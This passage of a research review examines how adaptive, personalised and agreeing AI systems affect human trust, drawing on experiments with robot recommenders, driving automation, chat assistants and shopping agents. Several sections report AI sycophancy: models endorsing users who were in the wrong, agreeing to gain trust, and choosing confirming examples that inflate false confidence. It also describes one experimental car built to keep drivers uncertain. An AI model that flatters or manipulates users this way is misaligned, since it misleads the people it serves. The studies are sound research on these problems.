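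Team performance was slightly higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives*, a press release from March 2024, describes the research as the first to show that both trust and team performance improve when a robot adapts. The experiment supports the claim about trust, but on performance it supports only the claim that participants felt they had done better.

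Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance hardly changed because participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. Participants behaved similarly with all three recommenders, and only the adaptive learner's advice came to match their behavior. If so, most of the additional agreements came from the recommender following the participants, and are weak evidence that participants relied on it more. Bhat and colleagues think this closer match led to the higher trust and lower workload. This is plausible because people may find it tiring to keep overruling advice, but the experiment did not vary agreement separately from the participants' priorities.

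### Starting with a good guess

The other 2024 experiment had 30 participants and used the informed prior, which Bhat and Shi had built from the choices of earlier participants. This time the three recommenders were hard to tell apart.

| Informed prior, 30 participants | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
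| Trust after the last building | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Agreements out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

Average trust (F(2,58) = 0.31, p = 0.74), agreements (p = 0.48) and team performance (p = 0.14) did not differ significantly between the strategies. Only intention to rely differed (p = 0.031), and it was lower for the adaptive learner than for the non-learner (p = 0.012).

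According to Bhat and Shi, the results were similar because the informed prior was already accurate. It came from the same task and the same student population, and most of those students put more weight on health than on time. The adaptive learner therefore started close to the right weights and had few opportunities to give better advice than the other two.

They conclude that personalised value alignment is beneficial only when a good prior is unavailable. But all three recommenders in the second experiment were already fairly well aligned with their users. The experiment found no detectable benefit from fine-tuning a good estimate for each person among 30 fairly similar people, which doesn't show that alignment is unimportant. A sample of that size could also have missed a small benefit.

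Comparing the two experiments makes an informed prior look even more valuable. Average trust was 0.65 for the adaptive learner that started from a uniform prior and 0.73 for the non-learner with the informed prior. Trust in the adaptive learner did not catch up later in the mission, as it should have if poor early advice had been the only problem. After the last building it was 0.64, against 0.81 for the non-learner. Early mistakes may have left a lasting impression, or 40 buildings may have been too few to learn the weights well. The comparison is only suggestive because different people took part in the two experiments.

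The within-subjects design could also have exaggerated the benefit of adaptation in the 24-person experiment. Someone who has just spent a mission overruling unsuitable advice may be unusually pleased with a recommender whose advice suits them. Bhat and Shi balanced the order with a three-by-three Latin square, so each strategy came first, second and third equally often. But a square of that size has only three orders, and each strategy directly follows only one of the other two, so the design can't fully separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of the one before it. Analyzing only each participant's first mission would avoid this problem, but would leave only about eight people per strategy.

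### What the fixed recommenders were trying to do

The results with the uniform prior depend heavily on what the fixed recommenders were optimising. In the 2023 paper, Bhat and colleagues say that the uniform distribution also set the weights for the two fixed strategies. Its mean over the range 0 to 1 is 0.5, so these recommenders presumably gave health and time equal weight. The 2024 papers don't state the weight used in the 24-person experiment, but it was probably also 0.5, since the accompanying simulation uses that value as the mean of the uniform prior.

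With the simulation's costs of ten points each for an injury and a delay, a recommender with equal weights never advises protection. Participants faced rather different costs. An injury took five points of health, while the 15 seconds needed to send the robot were 1% of a 25-minute mission. If health starts at 100, someone who cares equally about a percentage point of health and a percentage point of time should compare

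expected loss without the robot: 0.5 × 5 × d = 2.5d

loss with the robot: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

where d is the chance of a threat. She should send the robot whenever d is above 20%. A recommender that used the simulation's costs would need a health weight of about 0.83 to give her the same advice. So the informed prior's tilt towards health might partly reflect the units of the calculation, as well as how much people valued their soldier's safety.

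Bhat and colleagues give the ten-point costs only for the simulation, so the recommenders in the experiment may have used different ones. The agreement counts don't show whether they did. If the fixed recommenders had advised against the robot every time, 28 agreements would mean that participants sent it to only about 12 buildings, although 23 held threats. That would be surprising, though not impossible, for people who mostly cared more about health. Knowing how often each recommender advised sending the robot would answer the question, but the papers don't report it.

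The fixed recommenders seem to have suited few of the participants. Unlike them, the adaptive learner changed its weights during the mission and moved them towards the participant's. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it mainly compares suitable advice with unsuitable advice, and provides much less evidence about whether people prefer adaptive advice to fixed advice.

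A recommender fixed from the start at each participant's own preference weight would help separate the effect of well-fitted advice from the effect of learning. Participants had already stated their priorities on a slider before each mission, so the recommender could have used that answer, converted to the right units. If participants trusted it as much as the adaptive recommender, the benefit would come from the fit of the advice, and designers might do better to ask people what they want than to infer it from their choices. If participants trusted it less, they might be responding to the learning itself, or the slider might be a poor guide to what they want.

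Some evidence from music recommendation shows that fit can make a large difference to trust even without adaptation. Cheung and colleagues compared three recommenders that differed in accuracy but did not adapt. Listeners' trust already reflected these differences at their first rating, after ten songs, and stayed consistent afterwards. Users may therefore judge a recommender that spends its first ten recommendations learning mainly on its worst advice, although this study doesn't show how trust would have changed if an inaccurate recommender had improved.

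### Whether adaptation makes advice less predictable

People were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner when the prior was good, which Bhat and Shi did not expect. They suggest that even small adjustments may have made the learner seem unpredictable to participants, and cite research on teamwork that emphasises being able to anticipate a teammate's actions. They did not test this explanation. The trust questionnaire includes an item on how predictable the system's behaviour is, but they report only the overall score.

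Chance is one of at least two other explanations. Bhat and Shi tested seven outcomes in this experiment, and only one reached significance (p = 0.031). If the outcomes were independent and adaptation affected none of them, the probability of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold would be about 30%. The outcomes are related, so the true figure is probably lower, but one significant result out of seven is still fairly weak evidence.

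The other explanation is that the adaptive learner's advice really was slightly worse. Participants accepted about 36 of its 40 recommendations, so it had about four rejections per mission to learn from, and acceptances from a trusting user carry little information. A few hasty choices could have moved the recommender away from a good average weight. Team performance was lowest with the adaptive learner, which would fit this explanation, but that difference could easily be chance too.

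A more recent paper, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), measured predictability separately. Thirty people drove a simulated car while an automated car tried to merge into their lane. Each person encountered three versions of the automated car, 20 times each. One version behaved predictably and tended to give way. Another was designed to keep drivers uncertain about whether it would yield, so that they would be more cautious and let it in. The third switched between these two ways of driving, depending on how often it had recently merged successfully and whether it estimated that the driver expected it to yield.

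On a seven-point scale, the median trust rating was 5 for the predictable car, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. Drivers also found the switching car harder to anticipate than the predictable one (median 4 versus 6, p = 0.003). So a machine that changes its behaviour in response to a person can be harder to predict, and people may trust it less.

This only partly supports Bhat and Shi's explanation. The switching car adapted to serve its own goal, whereas the adaptive learner adapted to serve the participant's priorities. The predictable car also yielded the most, which may be why drivers trusted it. To test the explanation directly, researchers could ask participants in the search task to guess each recommendation before seeing it. If adaptation lowers reliance by making advice unpredictable, people should guess the adaptive learner's advice less accurately than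 the fixed recommender's, and those who guess worst should be the least willing to rely on it.

### How far the results extend

All 54 participants in the 2024 experiments were students at one university, with an average age of about 22. This matters most for the informed prior, because an average weight suits people who are similar to each other but can fail badly in a mixed population. If half of the users had a health weight of 0.3 and half had 0.9, the average of 0.6 would fit neither group, and an adaptive recommender would have much more to gain. Bhat and Shi acknowledge that such an accurate prior would be harder to obtain for a more diverse group. They also suggest that personalised adaptation may still help in tasks where people's priorities are more evenly divided than they were here.

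The task also made an effect of misalignment easier to find. More than half of the buildings held threats, and in the simulations, misaligned weights had damaged trust mainly in dangerous towns. Bhat and colleagues did not test with people whether misalignment matters less in a safer town. The recommenders had to learn only one number, for a choice between two actions. People choosing among dozens of products or treatments have more priorities for a recommender to learn, and fewer ways to check whether its advice served them.

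The researchers also assumed that preferences stay the same during a mission. The University of Michigan release quotes Bhat as saying that the next step is to drop this assumption, and gives the example of a searcher who takes more risks when time is running out. In that situation, a recommender with a good but fixed prior might become less suitable as the mission goes on, and comparing it with an adaptive one could give a different result.

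No independent replication of the experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026, although other researchers have studied the question using different tasks. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites the work of Bhat and colleagues and describes an experiment in which people label sets of images that represent human values, with suggestions from robots, only some of which behave as though they are aware of those values. The experiment begins by checking whether participants perceive the difference. Bhat and colleagues report no comparable check, so it is unclear whether their participants noticed that one recommender was adapting to their priorities or just found its advice less annoying.

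### Cars that adapt their driving style

Experiments on automated driving also test adaptation, but their evidence about recommenders is less direct because an automated car carries out its choices instead of recommending them. The driver still decides whether to let the automation continue, and can brake or take over if they disagree.

*Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences* (Natarajan, Akash and Misu, 2022) studied cars that adapt their driving style to the user's preferences. According to Bhat and colleagues' summary, users had more trust in cars that continuously adjusted their style to match users' changing preferences. This agrees with the 24-person search experiment and extends it to changing preferences.

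*Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compared three kinds of partly automated car in a study of 36 participants. One adapted to the driver's stated preference for driving style, one adapted to the driver's trust during particular road events, and one kept a fixed style. Drivers preferred the car that adapted to their trust, even over the one that adapted to their stated preference, and they took over from it less often than from either of the others.

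One possible reason is that driving-style preferences are not very stable. In the same experiment, drivers with higher trust favoured more aggressive driving, and both trust and the preference for aggressive driving were higher in events involving a pedestrian than in those involving other traffic. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that preferences were related to the driving scenario and to how aggressively the car was already driving. Pressing the brake was also related to preferences, so a car might be able to learn from it without asking the driver. But if the car treated every press as evidence of a lasting preference for gentle driving, it could misjudge a driver who was only nervous about one junction.

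It is also unclear which driving style the car should match. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of how cars position themselves in the lane, found that only some participants wanted a car that drove as they did. Most preferred a passive style that adjusted to traffic, whatever their own style was. Participants also struggled to tell the styles apart after each ride, and the results supported an earlier suggestion that people want a car that drives the way they *believe* they drive.

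A car that learned from someone's manual driving could thus reproduce it accurately and still seem wrong to them. Shah, Weber and Luedtke note in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that people can settle on stable preferences when a suitable interface lets them adjust the car's style themselves. When the study began, it was not known whether the style people choose resembles their own driving. A mismatch between the two would be a more basic problem than a poor prior for a recommender that infers preferences from behaviour, because more observations of how a person drives would not correct it.

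## Assistants that adapt to the user's opinions

In the search task, users can learn from bad outcomes that a recommender's priorities differ from their own. When a conversational assistant takes the user's side on a disputed question, there may be no outcome to learn from, because a discussion about taxes or a quarrel with a friend seldom ends with proof of who was right. So if agreement raises trust, the user has few ways to find out whether the assistant deserves it.

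### Why agreement can earn trust

People are drawn to others who share their attitudes, values and traits, according to the similarity-attraction hypothesis, which the psychologist Donn Byrne developed from experiments on attitudes. Eder and colleagues cite research suggesting that perceived similarity attracts people by making them feel understood and validated. They also cite an experiment from 2000 in which users preferred computer-generated voices with personalities like their own.

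Agreement can also raise trust through ordinary reasoning. Suppose a user is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and she thinks the assistant is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right half the time). If the assistant answers independently, a good one will agree with her 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time, and a poor one 50% of the time. When the assistant agrees, she should therefore raise the probability that it is good from 50% to about 60%.

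But if assistants repeat whatever the user believes, good and poor ones agree with her every time, so she can't judge their quality from their agreement. If she doesn't know this, she will still raise her estimate to 60% and trust the assistant more, although its advice is no better.

*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) was an early test of how value similarity relates to trust in artificial agents. The 89 participants teamed up with five different agents, and trusted an agent more if they rated its values as closer to their own. Participants rated both trust and value similarity themselves, so someone who liked an agent may have scored it highly on both.

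*How does value similarity affect human reliance* (2023) examined how people made ethical decisions with AI advice. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer more often if its recommendations had reflected ethical values similar to their own. Overall, however, the AI with dissimilar values had a larger effect on people's decisions.

These findings are compatible, because an AI can only change a decision it disagrees with. If a similar AI disagrees with someone on 10 of 100 decisions and persuades her 40% of the time, it would change 4 decisions. A dissimilar AI that disagrees on 40 of them and persuades her 25% of the time would change 10.

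### A thousand conversations

Eder and colleagues ran the largest direct test of agreement and trust. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK, asked each for their views on one of five public issues, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, and measured how extroverted they were. Each person then discussed the issue for three to five minutes with an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant a side to argue and either an extroverted or an introverted personality.

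People trusted the assistant more when it argued for their side. Trust was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation of closer alignment (standardised coefficient 0.218). The regression predicts that someone who moderately favours a proposal will give a trust rating of about 3.7 out of 5 to an assistant arguing for it and about 3.2 to one arguing against it. People also found agreeing assistants more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to. However, the user's opinion and the assistant's side together explained only about 5% of the variation in trust.

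Matching the assistant's personality to the user's did not increase trust. If anything, it was associated with slightly lower trust (coefficient −0.069). Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted assistant about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have struggled to keep a conversation going with a reserved assistant.

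The same model generated the arguments for both sides, so differences in knowledge can't explain the difference in trust. Supporters and opponents of space exploration rated an equally capable system differently, so they can't all have been well calibrated. However, the assistants didn't learn users' opinions and adapt to them. The experiment shows how people respond to an assistant that happens to agree with them, and a user who saw it change sides might respond differently.

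People also found agreeing assistants more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the regression predicts that someone with a moderate opinion will move about 0.35 points towards a disagreeing assistant's side and only about 0.05 towards an agreeing one's. Eder and colleagues checked whether people had moved less towards agreeing assistants because they were already at the end of the scale, and found that only 3% had started at an extreme.

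Another possible explanation is regression to the mean. People whose first answers happened to overstate their opinions would tend to answer more moderately the second time, which would look like persuasion by a disagreeing assistant and resistance to an agreeing one. A group that answered twice without a conversation would show how much of the gap this explains. Some of the persuasion was still real, because people who started with the same opinion ended with different opinions depending on which side the researchers had assigned to the assistant.

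### Agreement and praise

Assistants often combine agreement with compliments, and people may respond to the two differently. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied the two separately in an experiment where 224 people discussed driverless cars with assistants based on GPT-4o. All the assistants opened with a neutral overview. The adaptive ones then worked out the user's position and argued only for that side, while the consistent ones kept presenting both sides. Half of each kind praised the user with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other half kept a neutral, professional tone.

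The assistant's tone changed how users interpreted its agreement. They rated a neutral assistant as more authentic when it adapted to their opinion (4.09 on a seven-point scale) than when it stayed balanced (3.71), but a complimentary assistant as less authentic when it adapted (3.55) than when it stayed balanced (4.03). This interaction between tone and adaptation was significant (p = 0.033). Sun and Wang also linked authenticity to trust in their statistical model, and they conclude that agreement raises trust when the tone is neutral and lowers it when the tone is complimentary.

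This conclusion is indirect, because Sun and Wang report how stance and tone affected trust through perceived authenticity, but not the average trust for each of the four groups. Adaptation also reduced psychological reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when they think someone is pushing them (2.09 against 2.75), and lower reactance went with higher trust in the assistant's competence. Praise made the assistant seem more like a social presence, which also went with higher trust. A flattering assistant that agreed with users could therefore have lost trust by seeming less authentic and regained it through these other effects. The tones were also hard to tell apart, since users rated the complimentary assistants only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81).

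Users' comments help explain the role of tone. Among those whose assistant praised them and adapted to their opinions, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the assistant to a "yes man". One man with a neutral, adaptive assistant noticed that it was agreeing with him, but thought this was because he was making good points. He made the mistake in the 80% example, treating agreement as a judgement of his arguments when the assistant would have agreed with whatever he argued.

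People who used the neutral, adaptive assistant also most often kept or strengthened their initial opinion (72.9%, compared with 57.1% for the neutral, balanced assistant). Sun and Wang present this finding as exploratory, and opinions did not change significantly overall.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about people's own behaviour. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

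Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined being the person the forum had judged to be wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The other also varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat.

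The table gives the regression estimates for affirming replies compared with critical ones, in points on seven-point scales. Performance trust is belief in the adviser's capability, and moral trust is belief in its integrity.

| Effect of affirmation | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
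| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these effects were statistically significant. In the imagined conflicts, people put more trust in the reply that was worse by the forum's standard. The live chats had no such standard, and some participants may have been right.

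Cheng and colleagues varied whether people thought a reply was written by an AI. People reported less trust in a reply if they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much. A low score on a trust questionnaire therefore doesn't mean that an assistant has had little influence.

The effect of style partly resembles what Sun and Wang found. Affirmation raised moral trust less when the reply was warm and human-sounding (interaction = −0.57), though this difference was barely significant. Style didn't detectably change affirmation's effect on performance trust, belief in being right or willingness to repair the relationship.

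These experiments compared affirmation with criticism, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from people trusting an adviser that sides with them and how much from distrusting one that says they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval.

### Questions with correct answers

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found the opposite effect on trust. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half had standard ChatGPT as an assistant and half had a version instructed to agree with them. They gave a first answer to each question and then a final one. Before the final answer, they had to consult the assistant on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Half of each group saw the correct answer after each question.

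With standard ChatGPT, 94% of people consulted the assistant and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 58% with the agreeing version. Self-reported trust rose among users of standard ChatGPT. It fell significantly among users of the agreeing version who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016), but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26).

The behavioural measure is hard to interpret, because following an assistant that agrees with you means keeping your own answer. Of the people who used the agreeing version without seeing correct answers, 16 followed it on every question. Yet 15 of those 16 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it kept agreeing with them.

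Carro also excluded 70 people, some for not following instructions and some because the agreeing assistant had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The second reason could apply to only one group, so the people left in the two groups may have differed somewhat.

| Study | Subject | Agreement compared with | Did users learn who was right? | Trust in the agreeing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
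| Eder and colleagues | Public issues | Disagreement | No | Higher |
| Sun and Wang | Driverless cars | Balance | No | Depended on tone, through authenticity |
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts | Criticism | No | Higher |
| Carro | Factual questions | Standard ChatGPT | Half of them | Lower, clearly so where they learned the answer |

The difference probably arises partly because Carro's participants could catch the assistant endorsing a wrong answer, while people discussing taxes or a quarrel could not. The task also matters. Someone checking a date wants to be corrected if she is wrong, and she can see that an assistant that only repeats her guess is useless to her, even if she doesn't know the right answer. But a person describing a quarrel may want support as well as judgement.

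Tone is a third difference. Carro acknowledges that the assistant's agreement was highly exaggerated, which makes it hard to tell whether people objected to its manner or its answers. It would help to run an experiment in which the assistant answers factual questions in a neutral tone and only whether users learn the correct answers varies. If visible errors matter most, an assistant that agrees without exaggeration should keep people's trust until they see it make a mistake.

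### Confirmation without falsehood

An assistant can tell a user only true things and still mislead her by agreeing with her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly but misunderstands where her evidence comes from.

In their model, the user begins with some evidence, d₀, which gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks a hypothesis, h\*, according to these probabilities and tells the assistant. An unbiased assistant would ignore h\* and give her examples drawn from the world. A sycophantic one draws its next example, d₁, from p(d | h\*), the examples she would expect if h\* were true. She treats this as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule:

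p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

Averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples she might have received, the result is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

When an assistant draws its examples from users' own beliefs, the users are on average no closer to the truth than before, because each example turns up exactly as often as they already expected. Each user still grows more certain of her hypothesis, because she keeps receiving examples that fit it.

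A small example shows both effects. Suppose a user sees 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule behind them. She gives a 70% probability to "even numbers that go up by two" and 30% to "any even numbers", which is the true rule. Suppose one in ten sequences of even numbers goes up by two. If she proposes the first rule, the assistant offers 8, 10, 12, and her confidence in that rule rises to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96%. A second such example raises it above 99%.

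If she proposes the true rule instead, the assistant has a 90% chance of offering a sequence that rules out the wrong one. Across many users like her, the average probability they give the wrong rule stays at 70%, but most of them are now nearly certain of it. An unbiased assistant would have a 90% chance of ruling out the wrong rule with a single example, whichever rule she proposed.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who tried to discover the even-number rule over three rounds with an assistant based on GPT-5.1. One version of the assistant chose examples that fitted the user's hypothesis, a second chose examples that contradicted it, and a third gave random sequences of even numbers. The examples from all three obeyed the true rule. A fourth version had instructions to praise and validate the user, and a fifth had no special instructions about choosing examples.

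Of the people who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule. The rate was 14.1% with contradicting examples, 11.8% with the validating assistant, 8.4% with confirming examples and 5.9% with the default assistant. Confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 with confirming examples and by 5.4 with the default assistant, but fell by 20.6 with contradicting examples and by 56.8 with random sequences. Most people who saw random sequences still hadn't found the rule, so losing confidence was appropriate.

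The difference between random sequences and the default assistant was large and clear. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples was not significant (p = 0.14), so the experiment gives stronger evidence that selected examples inflate confidence than that they prevent discovery. The default assistant also did no better than the one instructed to validate people, which suggests that avoiding flattery is not enough if the assistant still selects evidence to suit the user.

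Batista and Griffiths didn't measure trust. But the updates in their model depend on the user believing that the assistant's examples are a fair sample, and a user who trusts the assistant is presumably more likely to believe this. A user's confidence can also change without their position changing. Eder and colleagues found that agreeing assistants hardly changed people's positions, but that result leaves open whether people became surer of what they already thought.

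### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, and people might recognize that an assistant is just being agreeable after using it for longer. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on longer use. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people in the US to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group without one. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The neutral assistant used a second model call to remove validating language from its replies, which provides the baseline that Cheng and colleagues lacked.

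Users of the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than users of the neutral one, and this feeling grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful and expressed stronger intentions to act on the advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from close friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale. Users of the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

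The main outcomes did not include a trust questionnaire, so the study can't show whether trust changed. Seeking advice and intending to follow it are closer to reliance than to trust. The assistants also kept no memory between conversations, so they affirmed users repeatedly without gradually learning their opinions.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of assistant, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. This suggests that people can prefer an agreeable adviser without thinking its advice is better.

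### Whether assistants should adapt to opinions

The argument against adapting is that an assistant that adapts to the user's opinions is no longer useful as a second opinion, yet may still make the user more confident and more trusting. Commercial incentives could make this worse. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy if it makes people return, and that training on users' ratings can reinforce it. Eder and colleagues propose letting users configure how far an assistant adapts to their views, but the choices Ibrahim and colleagues observed suggest many users would keep the agreeable setting.

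The case for adapting is that users' opinions often contain information the assistant lacks. A user knows more about her own tastes, her friends and what has already failed. On questions of taste, advice should be judged by her opinion. Sun and Wang's results on reactance add a practical argument, since a user who feels pushed by an assistant may stop listening before she hears what she needs to.

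An assistant also has to be able to revise its answers in response to new information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that deferring to a user's false claim is a failure of this ability. They gave models factual questions along with a claim about the answer, and varied the claim's source. Models followed false claims from experts, textbooks and tools as well as from users, and followed more credible sources more often. Telling a model that the user would never see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if models agree only to please the user.

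Models that deferred less to users also tended to adopt fewer suggestions from credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% when it came from a credible source, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so some of Opus 5's resistance consisted of rejecting good corrections. Instructions against sycophancy also reduced deference to both users and reliable sources.

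Shapira and colleagues therefore recommend testing both behaviours when judging a remedy for sycophancy. An assistant that never gives way would pass a test made up only of users' mistakes, but it would advise users poorly when they are right, giving them good reason to trust it less.

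## Personalised products, personalised wording and the costs of adapting

A shopper can usually judge whether a recommended camera suits her, but she can't easily tell whether the shop recommended it for that reason or because it has the highest profit margin. Research on trust in shopping recommenders has therefore examined the motives customers attribute to them as well as the quality of their advice. Early studies looked at recommenders that asked customers what they wanted, and later studies looked at ones that infer it from data about them.

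### Cognitive and emotional trust

Komiak's thesis *The impact of internalization and familiarity on trust and adoption of recommendation agents* (2003) reports a laboratory experiment on product recommenders, which this literature calls recommendation agents. Komiak expected customers to trust an agent more if they felt it represented their real needs. The results supported this, and customers with more trust were more willing to adopt the agent. In a 2006 article, Komiak and Izak Benbasat call this kind of perception "personalisation", and later researchers often cite the article as evidence that personalisation raises trust.

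Komiak distinguished cognitive trust, a reasoned belief about the agent (for example, that it is honest), from emotional trust, a feeling of security and comfort about relying on it. A customer might believe that an agent knows a lot about cameras and still feel uneasy about letting it buy one for her. Komiak found that emotional trust mattered more when customers considered handing the whole decision to the agent than when they considered using it as a decision aid, and that the reverse was true of cognitive trust.

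Customers also seemed to make up their minds early, like the listeners in Cheung and colleagues' music experiment. Familiarity had little overall effect on their willingness to adopt an agent. When 49 of them thought aloud, the number of thoughts that built trust or distrust fell by almost half between the first and second interactions, then levelled off.

An important weakness of the evidence on personalisation is that it relates trust to *perceived* personalisation. Suppose 100 customers use the same agent. Half are easily pleased and give it 6 out of 7 for both personalisation and trust, while the rest give it 4 for both. The two ratings will correlate perfectly, although the agent treated everyone alike. Trust could also increase perceived personalisation, if people who already trust an agent are quicker to believe it understands them.

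Researchers can avoid both problems by assigning personalisation at random. If customers who get a personalised agent then trust it more, temperament can't explain the difference. Asking whether customers noticed the personalisation is still a useful check, because those who didn't can hardly be responding to the fact that the agent is personalised, though they may still respond to better advice.

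### Competence, benevolence and integrity

*Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents* (Benbasat and Wang, 2005) applied a model of trust between people to shopping agents. The model includes beliefs about an agent's competence (whether it can find suitable products), benevolence (whether it acts for the customer rather than for a merchant or manufacturer) and integrity (roughly, whether it is honest). In the paper's laboratory experiment, customers treated agents as social actors and attributed benevolence and integrity to them as well as competence.

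Different factors affect these beliefs. *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs* (Wang and Benbasat, 2016) reports a later experiment in which three factors affected only belief in the agent's competence: perceived advice quality, the effort of using the agent, and the feeling that it restricted how one could choose. Perceived transparency, meaning how well customers felt they understood the agent, affected all three beliefs.

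If that is right, better personalisation may convince a customer that an agent is competent without convincing her that it acts in her interest. Suppose the agent learns that she never compares prices. It could use this to save her time, or to show her the most expensive camera she would buy. Both uses require an accurate picture of her, so she can infer little about the agent's purpose from its accuracy.

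In *Recommendation quality, transparency, and website quality for trust-building in recommendation agents*, Nilashi, Jannach and colleagues (2016) surveyed people about two popular shopping sites and found that transparency mattered as much for trust as recommendation quality. They used real shops, which makes the finding more realistic than one from a site built for a study. But they measured everything through customers' perceptions, so a general liking for a shop could have raised all the ratings together.

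A meta-analysis by Ebrahimi, Ghasemaghaei and Benbasat (2022), *The Impact of Trust and Recommendation Quality on Adopting Interactive and Non-Interactive*, combined studies of agents that question customers with studies of agents that infer their needs from data. It treated trust as a cause of adoption, so it does not show whether personalisation raises trust. It did find that the effect of recommendation quality depended on how the agent learned about customers. Quality strongly influenced customers' reasoned attitudes towards agents that asked questions, while for agents that inferred needs it mainly influenced customers' feelings.

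### The same arguments in personal terms

Shopping agents usually personalise the product and its presentation together. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) separated the two by changing the wording of an assistant's answers while keeping its arguments the same.

The researchers analysed data from 407 people recruited in the UK. Each person read about a fictional city that planned to build automatic flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and gave their decision and rating again. The assistant had instructions not to recommend a decision or openly disagree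 with the experts, but its answers ended by encouraging participants to re-evaluate the budget.

Participants had earlier given their occupation or field of study and their hobbies. For half of them, the assistant said it would explain things in terms of their background, then used analogies and vocabulary from it. A nurse and an accountant would get the same objections to the budget with different comparisons. Yazan and colleagues also varied warmth, comparing a neutral assistant with one that used greetings, praise and emojis. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations.

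| | Neutral, plain | Neutral, tailored | Warm, plain | Warm, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust (1–7) | 4.60 | 4.44 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| Competent trust (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.80 | 4.87 | 4.79 |
| Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | 11.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Switched from approving to rejecting the budget | 60% | 54% | 58% | 56% |

Neither kind of trust differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.89 for emotional trust and p = 0.35 for competent trust). Participants did notice the tailoring, which raised their ratings of how far the assistant had used their background from 3.87 to 5.63 out of 7. The result suggests that noticeable personalisation is not enough to raise trust. This doesn't contradict Komiak, because people can see that an assistant has mentioned their job without feeling that it represents their needs.

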